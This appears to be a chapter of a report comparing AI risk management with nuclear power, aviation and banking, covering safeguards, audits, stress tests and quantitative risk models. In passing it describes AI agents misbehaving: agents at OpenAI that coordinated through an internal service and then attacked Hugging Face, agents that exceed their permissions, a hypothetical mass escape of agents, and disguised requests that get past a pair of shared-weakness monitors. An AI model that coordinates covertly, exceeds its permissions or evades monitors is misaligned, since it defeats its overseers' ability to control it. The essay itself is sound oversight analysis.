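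Both industries also collect reports of incidents that harmed nobody. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of turning off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo about the danger, but the company did not warn other plants in time.

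### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors in operation shut down as designed, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, which had prepared for one of about 6 metres. Seawater flooded the basements that held most of the generators and switchboards, and only one of the 13 generators kept supplying power. That generator was on higher ground and was cooled by air rather than seawater. Staff used it to save two other reactors, but the three that had been running melted down.

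The spare generators would have protected the plant well against random breakdowns, but a single flood could reach nearly all of them. The owner, TEPCO, had reason to expect such a flood, because its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences. More calculation would not have helped much, since TEPCO already had the estimate it needed. A commission of the Japanese parliament later called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

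Radiation from the Fukushima accident has killed very few people, if any. The prefecture's authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed, though the earthquake and tsunami would have driven some of those people from their homes anyway. The American safety goals would not cover most of this harm, because they are limited to deaths from radiation and exclude contaminated land. After the accident, the NRC considered a separate policy for such losses, but in 2013 it decided to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

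The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total. At the American benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, we would expect about two accidents in that time. There have been three famous ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is too few to show that the true rate is above the benchmark. But they are enough to rule out the much lower rates that some designers have claimed, at least for the world's reactors as a whole.

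### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. The pilots tried to bring the nose back up while several alarms sounded. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

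FAA rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor because it had classified an unwanted activation of the program as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's error was in deciding which failures needed the strictest treatment, before any calculation of probabilities.

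Outside checks did not correct it. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, and Boeing's staff did much of this work on the MAX. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came before the new version was ready. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification, and the FAA now asks manufacturers in its guidance to document how quickly they expect pilots to react.

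### What carries over to AI?

A reactor has a known design, and engineers can look up how often its pumps and valves have failed in other plants. Nobody has comparable records for the parts of a trained AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular group of them works as a separate component like a valve. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probabilities for the rest. AI developers cannot currently give such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI.

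A reactor's safeguards are also easier to make independent of each other than an AI model's. Engineers can put one generator on a hill and another in a basement, but two AI safeguards may share a hidden weakness. If a company uses one model to monitor another and trains both on similar data, the same disguised request may get past both. Engineers estimate the 5% in the generator example from records of real equipment. No comparable record exists for the safeguards around AI models, and people who want to misuse a model will search for requests that defeat all of them at once. The NRC could leave sabotage out of its goals, but an estimate of AI risk must include deliberate misuse to be useful.

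However, besides the model, a frontier AI system includes sandboxes, passwords and network connections, which are ordinary software that engineers can inspect piece by piece. They could apply aviation's rule about single failures without estimating probabilities, by assuming that the model will misbehave and checking that no disaster follows unless something else fails too. They could also look for connections that supposedly separate safeguards share. Such a search might have found the internal service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board before they attacked Hugging Face. It would give less protection against a very capable model, which could look for the remaining gaps itself.

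Incident reporting needs even less understanding of the model, because people can record what a system did before they know why. In *Invisible Risk*, Saarinen (2026) compares the AI industry with the one that produced Chernobyl, and recommends compulsory reporting and independent oversight for AI. He argues that both industries combined opaque technology with international rivalry, weak early regulation and suppressed warnings. The comparison would be stronger if it included industries that had the same faults and avoided disaster, but the missed warnings before the Washington crash and Three Mile Island are enough to justify reporting without it.

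Requiring approval before operation is harder to apply to AI. A regulator needs a standard to judge against. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, while OpenAI took less than two months to replace a model it had withheld. A regulator without its own experts would probably have to rely on the companies' staff, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Like AI companies, older hazardous industries began operating before they had worked out how to be safe. The NRC adopted its safety goals almost 30 years after American power reactors began running, and it started serious work on the goals only after Three Mile Island. Behrens and Özcan find the same pattern in dam safety, where the United States introduced rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. Critics can fairly answer that AI companies should learn from this history instead of repeating it. But the accidents also gave engineers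 data on failure rates, lists of shared causes of failure, and much of their knowledge of how people behave in an emergency. AI companies can copy the procedures immediately, but they would have to get most of this information from tests and near misses.

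## How do banks guard against rare, very large losses?

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that AI developers should look to finance rather than nuclear power. Its reason is that AI products change every few months and a bank can lose millions in seconds, while reactor designs stay much the same for decades. Banks also have long experience of controlling clever employees who profit from taking risks. Some of their controls make a huge loss less likely, and others help the bank survive one.

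### Position limits and the three lines of defence

The simplest control is a position limit, which caps the size of the bet a trader or trading desk may hold. It works without any estimate of how likely the bet is to fail, but someone other than the trader has to enforce it. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 because nobody enforced limits on Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office. His official job was to make nearly riskless trades, but he also ran the department that recorded and settled them, which let him hide enormous bets on Japanese shares. Internal auditors had warned in 1994 that one person should not do both jobs, but managers left him in both. He lost £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital.

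Banks now divide risk work among three lines of defence. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, describes these as business units, risk management teams, and internal audit and control functions. Traders and lenders in the first line are responsible for the risks they take. Risk managers in the second line set limits, monitor positions and challenge the first line's decisions. Internal auditors in the third line check whether the other two are doing their jobs properly, and report to the board of directors.

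The arrangement is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. When Huibers surveyed internal auditors in 166 countries in 2015, 75% said their organisation used it. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya concluded in 2018 that nobody had tested whether it worked. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto argued in 2015 that the second line is often too close to the people making the profits and lacks the expertise to challenge them.

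At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that train models and turn them into products. The second would be a risk team that gains nothing from a release, and the third would be internal audit. Safety researchers who build a filter belong in the first line for that filter, because otherwise they would be checking their own work. AI Frontiers recommends that AI companies also copy banks by making one person responsible for each kind of risk and having these people meet regularly as a committee. Such a committee might have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs it missed in May 2026.

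A company can also apply the equivalent of position limits to AI agents by capping how many run at once, restricting which passwords they hold, and limiting how long they work before a person has to approve the next step. It can set these limits without estimating how likely the agents are to misbehave. Limits on what a model tells people are harder to set, because a bank can measure its bets in dollars but no comparable unit exists for the danger in a million answers about biology.

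### Risk officers and internal auditors

A chief risk officer leads the second line. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a BIS summary of the Basel Committee's standards, calls for an officer with enough stature, independence and resources, and access to the board. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, so that a chief executive alone cannot remove an officer who objects. Managers should tell the board when anyone breaches a risk limit, and pay should reflect the risks employees take as well as the profits they make.

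Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had a chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic. She told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that managers had ignored her warnings and moved her to a job dealing with regulators. When Lehman exceeded its risk limits, its managers raised them. They also left many of its property investments out of its stress tests, according to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. In Britain, Paul Moore, a senior risk manager at HBOS, said that the bank had dismissed him in 2004 because he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS denied the connection. The bank needed a government rescue in 2008.

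A risk officer at an AI company would need the authority to delay a release or stop a training run, and a board willing to back those decisions. Lehman's experience suggests that the title alone achieves very little. The most useful protection is probably a rule that prevents the chief executive from dismissing the officer, who would otherwise have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Directors also need to know whether they can trust what the risk officer tells them. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that AI companies set up internal audit teams. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to have such teams at the time. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a model may play down its dangers. Internal auditors report directly to the board, and executives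 cannot interfere with their work.

These auditors would examine the company's risk management rather than its models. They might repeat a risk calculation, attend development team meetings, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone notices. Schuett suggests starting with two auditors and a head, then growing to three to five auditors over two years. The team could also receive complaints from staff who fear retaliation.

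That is a small team for a company the size of OpenAI, but some important checks take little time. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor with lists of safeguards and tests could have noticed that OpenAI was running some hacking tests without its monitoring software.

Schuett concedes that audits would cause friction and delay releases, and that their value depends heavily on the auditors' ability. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but they do not show that it prevents disasters. Nobody has studied its effect in AI companies.

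### Who checks the models?

Banks also rely on models, but theirs are usually formulas or programs that estimate something, such as the value of a bond or the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, warned that a model can be wrong and that people can use a sound model for something it does not suit. The guidance asked banks to have people with no stake in the result validate each model, and to review each model at least once a year. Validators were to provide "effective challenge", which depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

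JPMorgan Chase ignored much of this in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on huge bets on company debt. In January of that year, the bank had adopted a new model that cut the bets' estimated risk roughly in half. The bank's reviewers had approved the model without enough testing. It ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

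The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but lets banks decide when to review their models. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it takes extra care.

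The new guidance covers simpler AI models but not AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Both are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and the other regulators would ask for public comment on banks' use of both.

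The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that it creates no new requirements. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may therefore need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This principle is sensible for AI companies too, but the framework applies to banks that use AI, not the companies that build it.

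Independent validation would be fairly easy for an AI company to adopt. People who did not train a model, and whose bonuses do not depend on its release, could repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and question what the results mean. They could also compare forecasts with outcomes, as banks do. Before a release, the company would predict how many times per million tasks its agents will exceed their permissions, and validators would later check the prediction against the logs. If the actual rate was ten times higher than predicted, the company would have good reason to doubt its other estimates too. However, an accurate forecast of small violations would be little evidence of whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

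### Value at risk and expected shortfall

For years the standard measure of a bank's trading risk was value at risk. The 99% value at risk is the loss that a bank has at most a 1% chance of exceeding over a set period, such as ten days. Expected shortfall instead measures the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose that a trade has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% value at risk is zero. It would still be zero if the possible loss were $100 billion. But half of the worst 1% of cases are losses of $1 billion, so the expected shortfall is

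$$\frac{0.5\% \times \$1\text{ billion} + 0.5\% \times \$0}{1\%} = \$500\text{ million}.$$

The difference matters even more for a bank with several such trades. If three of them are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5%, which is high enough to affect the value at risk. If all three always fail together, the chance of a loss is only 0.5%, and the value at risk leaves out a possible loss of $3 billion.

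| Trades, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0 | $500 million |
| Three, independent | $1 billion | About $1.01 billion |
| Three that always fail together | $0 | $1.5 billion |

A bank that relied on value at risk would conclude that the most dangerous of these combinations was as safe as holding no trades. A trader whose limit was set in value at risk could take such bets without using any of that limit.

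Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, failed in 1998 because it underestimated how likely its bets were to lose money together. Two of its partners had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. The fund bet that price gaps between similar bonds would narrow, and it spread these bets across many countries. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion from its investors and partners and $125 billion in assets, mostly bought with borrowed money.

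To see why the spread of bets mattered, suppose that a fund holds $n$ bets, each with the same typical daily swing $s$, and that each pair of bets has correlation $\rho$. The typical swing of the whole fund is then

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

If a fund holds 100 unrelated bets that each typically swing by $1 million, the whole fund typically swings by only $10 million, because most gains and losses cancel out. If the correlation between the bets rises to 0.3, the fund's typical swing grows to about $55 million, though no single bet has become riskier.

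In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, and price gaps widened in markets that had seemed unrelated. The finance professor Philippe Jorion later estimated that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had aimed for a typical daily gain or loss of about $45 million. On August 21 it lost $553 million. By late September it had lost about nine-tenths of its capital, and 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. A US government working group concluded in 1999 that the fund had underestimated the chance of so many markets moving against it at once. The Russian default made supposedly separate protections fail together, as the flood at Fukushima did when it disabled the plant's generators.

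Many banks made similar mistakes before 2008. Their mortgage models used data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed the bell curve, even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so the better explanation was that the models were wrong.

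BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) says that banks held materially too little capital against their trading positions before the financial crisis. The Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, to better capture the risk of rare, very large losses. It also required banks to base the estimate on a period of market stress, limited how far they could reduce their capital by claiming that their bets offset one another, and let supervisors withdraw approval of a single trading desk's model. It estimated that the new rules would raise the median bank's capital requirement for market risk by about 22%. The rules were due to start in 2019, but several jurisdictions have postponed them, the European Union more than once.

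Expected shortfall includes extreme losses, but someone still has to estimate them. If losses follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the expected shortfall is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the value at risk. That is 1.5 times for $\alpha = 3$ and 11 times for $\alpha = 1.1$. Nobody knows $\alpha$ for deaths from AI, so if an AI company adopted the measure, the figure it reported would depend mostly on the $\alpha$ it assumed.

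This also weakens the argument that finance is a good model for AI companies because its risks change fast. Banks handle sudden price changes well when they have thousands of days of data on similar trades. They did worst in 2008 with new kinds of mortgage securities, which they had little data on. AI companies nearly always have little data on their risks. But the new framework makes banks hold extra capital for risks they lack the data to model, and an AI company could likewise treat a danger it cannot measure as a reason for stricter safeguards, instead of counting it as zero.

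### Capital and stress tests

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors or lenders. If a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $92 billion, it can lose $8 billion and still repay everyone. To check whether banks have enough capital, regulators choose a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimate what each bank would lose.

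American regulators ran stress tests on the 19 largest banks in the spring of 2009. They published each bank's results and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion. Economists at the New York Fed found a year later that investors had already guessed which banks were short of capital, but had not known by how much. Common equity, the strongest form of capital, rose at the largest banks from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by the end of 2014, partly because of stricter capital rules. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that banks facing the tests also lent less, especially to riskier borrowers.

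European tests were less reliable. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed comfortably in July 2011, and governments had to break it up three months later. The test had not treated Dexia's government bonds as seriously at risk. Large American banks came through the 2020 recession well, but trillions of dollars in government support made this a weak test of their strength.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because interest rates fell in the most severe scenarios of those years. The bank had also changed its model assumptions in ways that made its interest-rate risk look smaller, and it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

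This evidence suggests that stress tests made banks better able to withstand the kind of crisis regulators had in mind, but did much less to protect them from other dangers.

AI companies could use stress tests without estimating probabilities. An outside body would choose a scenario, such as the theft of a model or the escape of several hundred agents on a holiday weekend. The company would have to show who would notice, how quickly they could shut the system down, and what they would do if the monitoring software had failed too. OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that it would have failed such a test in July 2026. Some tests should be surprise drills, because a company that knows the scenario in advance can prepare for that scenario alone. The Federal Reserve's October 2025 proposal to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for comment raises the same concern.

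A second test could examine how long the company's money would last without a new release. If it would run out after three months, managers will find it very hard to pause after a serious warning. Enough capital to survive a long pause would make it easier to stop before a catastrophe, though it would not cover the losses from one.

### Resident examiners

Large American banks also have government examiners working in their offices all year. The OCC had about 65 at JPMorgan in 2012, but they did not follow up on the reports they received of breached limits, and they missed the danger in the London trades. Examiners who spend years inside one bank can come to share its view of what is normal.

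Still, there is better evidence that supervision works than that the three lines of defence do. In 1983 a regional regulator of American savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions it oversaw went on to take more risks and fail more often than similar ones elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, so the loss of supervision is the most likely cause.

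A source told Reuters that AI now comes up in every bank examination, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators want to know how banks limit their AI agents, track the agents' decisions and shut the agents down.

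Examiners at an AI company could ask the same questions about systems the public has not yet seen. METR and Redwood arrived only after the July attack, whereas a resident examiner could have read the internal reports in May. Some AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators on a similar basis, but those evaluators would lack a bank examiner's legal powers. A government would also have to find people who understand frontier AI and would accept a public salary.

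### When the loss is not in money

Bank controls assume that losses are financial, that capital can absorb them and that the bank's owners will bear at least part of them. When a JPMorgan trader lost $6 billion in 2012, the shareholders were poorer, but the bank carried on and still made a profit of about $21 billion that year.

None of these assumptions holds for deaths among people outside an AI company. Capital could at most pay compensation. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, more than any company is worth. AI Frontiers notes that when a terrorist uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, society suffers the harm rather than the developer, and it recommends environmental risk assessment as the better guide to such harms.

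Bank failures, like AI disasters, can harm outsiders. Many of the people who lost jobs and homes after 2008 had no connection with the banks that failed, and governments bore some of the banks' losses. This is one reason governments regulate banks more strictly than most companies. An AI company's owners also have something to lose from a disaster, including their investment. But once the possible harm exceeds the value of everything the company owns, the owners lose nothing more if the harm is larger, so their own interest is a poor guide to how much they should spend on prevention.

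Controls that prevent losses therefore transfer better to AI than controls that absorb them. Position limits, independent validation, internal audit and resident examiners can all stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, whereas capital can do so only by funding a pause. Prevention would also have to be stricter than it is in banking. A bank can tolerate an occasional breach of a trading limit because its capital covers the likely loss. JPMorgan's London office breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank survived. An AI company would have no comparable reserve to absorb the harm from a breach, so software should automatically enforce the limits on its most dangerous systems, and only someone outside the team running a system should be able to raise them.

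## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will melt, and banks estimate how much they could lose on their worst days. AI companies mostly report how well a model does on tests of dangerous abilities, and add safeguards if a score crosses a capability threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach never measures the risk itself. The company therefore cannot tell how much its safeguards have lowered the risk, or whether they are enough.

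A new model that solves twice as many hacking problems as the last one may not double the danger to hospitals, which also depends on how many criminals want to attack them, how often they try, and how quickly hospitals repair their software. If criminals could already break in easily but rarely managed to collect a ransom, a model that is better at breaking in would add little danger. Two models with the same score can also pose different risks, for example if anyone can download one of them and remove its safeguards. Abilities that look harmless in separate tests may be dangerous in combination.

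SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to bridge this gap with risk models, which trace the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm and put a number on each step.

### How SaferAI builds a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin with a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They keep a few that are realistic, mostly resemble past attacks, and seem likely to become worse with AI. The expected damage from each scenario is then

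$$\text{damage per year} = N \times k \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $k$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a success. They break $P$ down into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The chance of each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded.

The researchers first estimate these figures for attackers without useful AI, using past cases and reports from police and security companies. To check that expert reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer a list of 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one person.

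Estimating the effect of AI is harder, because there are few direct measurements of how much it helps real attackers. SaferAI asks experts to infer the effect from test results. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step of an attack with full access to a model that could solve one particular test problem but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and the work can take up to a month part-time.

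Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each figure from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage instead of one number. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, because someone who overestimates one step may well overestimate the others. The method can also represent a shared cause, such as attackers' skill, that affects several steps. It leaves out at least one important connection, since more people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often.

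### A worked example

Suppose that various groups make ten attempts a year at a deadly attack that requires four steps, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers are invented. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$10 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.018 \text{ a year},$$

or about one every 56 years. If AI doubles the chances of two of the steps, the figure rises to 0.072, about one every 14 years. The chance of at least one successful attack within a decade goes from 16% to 51%.

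| Change to the invented example | Successful attacks a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.018 | 56 years |
| AI doubles the chances of two steps | 0.072 | 14 years |
| AI doubles two steps, and the number of attempts doubles too | 0.144 | 7 years |
| AI makes the first step certain | 0.06 | 17 years |
| AI makes the last and hardest step certain | 0.18 | 6 years |

The last two rows show why analysts look for the hardest step. AI can raise the total much more by solving that step than by perfecting one that attackers often manage already. A company with limited testing time should therefore test most carefully whether its model helps with the hardest step.

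The example also shows how quickly errors build up. If each of the four chances could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 81$$

in either direction. The true rate might be one successful attack in 4,500 years, or about three every two years.

A factor of 81 is the extreme case, in which all four estimates are too high or all four are too low. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out. When each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, the product has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine. The range is then still wide, from one attack every 500 years to one every six years. If the errors share a cause, such as a general tendency to exaggerate what AI can do, the range widens towards a factor of 81. Neither range includes uncertainty about the number of attempts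 or whether these are the right four steps.

### What the cyber models found

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. In seven of the nine, the expected damage was higher if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025. The increase was largest for the amateurs' fraudulent emails. Depending on the scenario, AI raised the number of attacks, their chance of success, or the damage they did.

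Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

Human experts and AI both estimated the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

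In the remaining two scenarios, spying by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the total risk, though this was partly a product of the method. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled hackers, and small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large one. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average.

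Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their risk models omit any improvement in defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of the current danger.

For mass-casualty events, the method has two larger gaps. The cyber models measure harm in dollars, even when the target is a power or water system, so they don't estimate deaths. The experts also describe their uncertainty about the average damage rather than the full range of possible damage. Someone estimating an average is likely to think of ordinary attacks and leave out the rare extremes. Murray and colleagues concede that this probably underestimates the total when losses are fat-tailed, and recommend modelling the tail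 separately.

### Rough bands and imagined disasters

Analysts can use rough probabilities if the evidence doesn't support precise ones. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place each risk in a broad probability band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice so that others can challenge them.

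Wisakanto and colleagues also search for dangers differently from SaferAI, which starts from known types of attack. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and ask how each could lead to harm. Their method is more likely to uncover an unfamiliar danger, but Murray and colleagues say it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

A broad probability band implies less precision than a decimal, but using one does not improve anyone's knowledge. In the worked example, an error of a factor of 81 in either direction covers almost four bands that each span a factor of ten, so an assessor who chose just one band would still be claiming too much precision.

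Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that someone must think of an event before anyone can estimate its probability. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who counts only the first group would put the expected loss from AI catastrophes at zero. To enlarge the second group, they propose a regular exercise in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each.

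Their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes by then and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss. Underwriters would estimate both for every imagined scenario and add up the results.

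The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario also specified the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers could work out which of their customers were in the affected area.

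This is a good precedent for estimating damage but not probability, because the insurers only had to assume that the bomb went off. They know far more about the value of buildings in Atlanta than about terrorists' plans. For an AI catastrophe, the probability is usually more disputed than the damage.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one of them. Carpenter and colleagues hope that detail will instead calm exaggerated fears by showing how much has to go wrong. That will work only if underwriters estimate the probability of each step separately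 instead of judging how convincing the story is. Keeping the underwriters separate from the people who write the scenarios should help.

### What do experts estimate?

In a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, conducted between September and November 2025, 272 experts in 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030 for each of 24 AI risks. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", if current trends continue. The highest probabilities were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

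The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Even then, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The survey did not specify the precautions, so different experts may have imagined very different policies.

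Losses of more than $100 billion or grave harm to democracy also counted as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that AI will kill a million people. The overall chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 can't be calculated from the 18 figures alone, because it depends on how the risks are related. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the overall chance would be 85%. If the same few events accounted for all of them, it could be close to 10%. The survey did not include a question about this overall chance.

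The choice of experts may have raised the figures. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a long survey about them. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and others put themselves forward. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might vary between similar panels, but does not measure how accurate such panels are.

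A narrower question gives an answer that is easier to interpret. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the yearly risk stayed the same for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

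The historical record is not enough to determine which figure is closer. The chance of 80 years without such an epidemic is 79% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 30% if the yearly risk is 1.5%. It is also unclear how many such epidemics have occurred. Many virologists think that the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed several hundred thousand people, came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

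The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compares forecasters' predictions with the results of the Massachusetts trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason for caution about the 1.5%, which came from experts of the same kind. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

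The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. That is reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. The forecasters' estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. Such agreement can come from better evidence or from people copying each other. A forecast of how many novices will finish a task is also much easier to check than a forecast of an epidemic that may never happen.

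### Is a poor estimate better than none?

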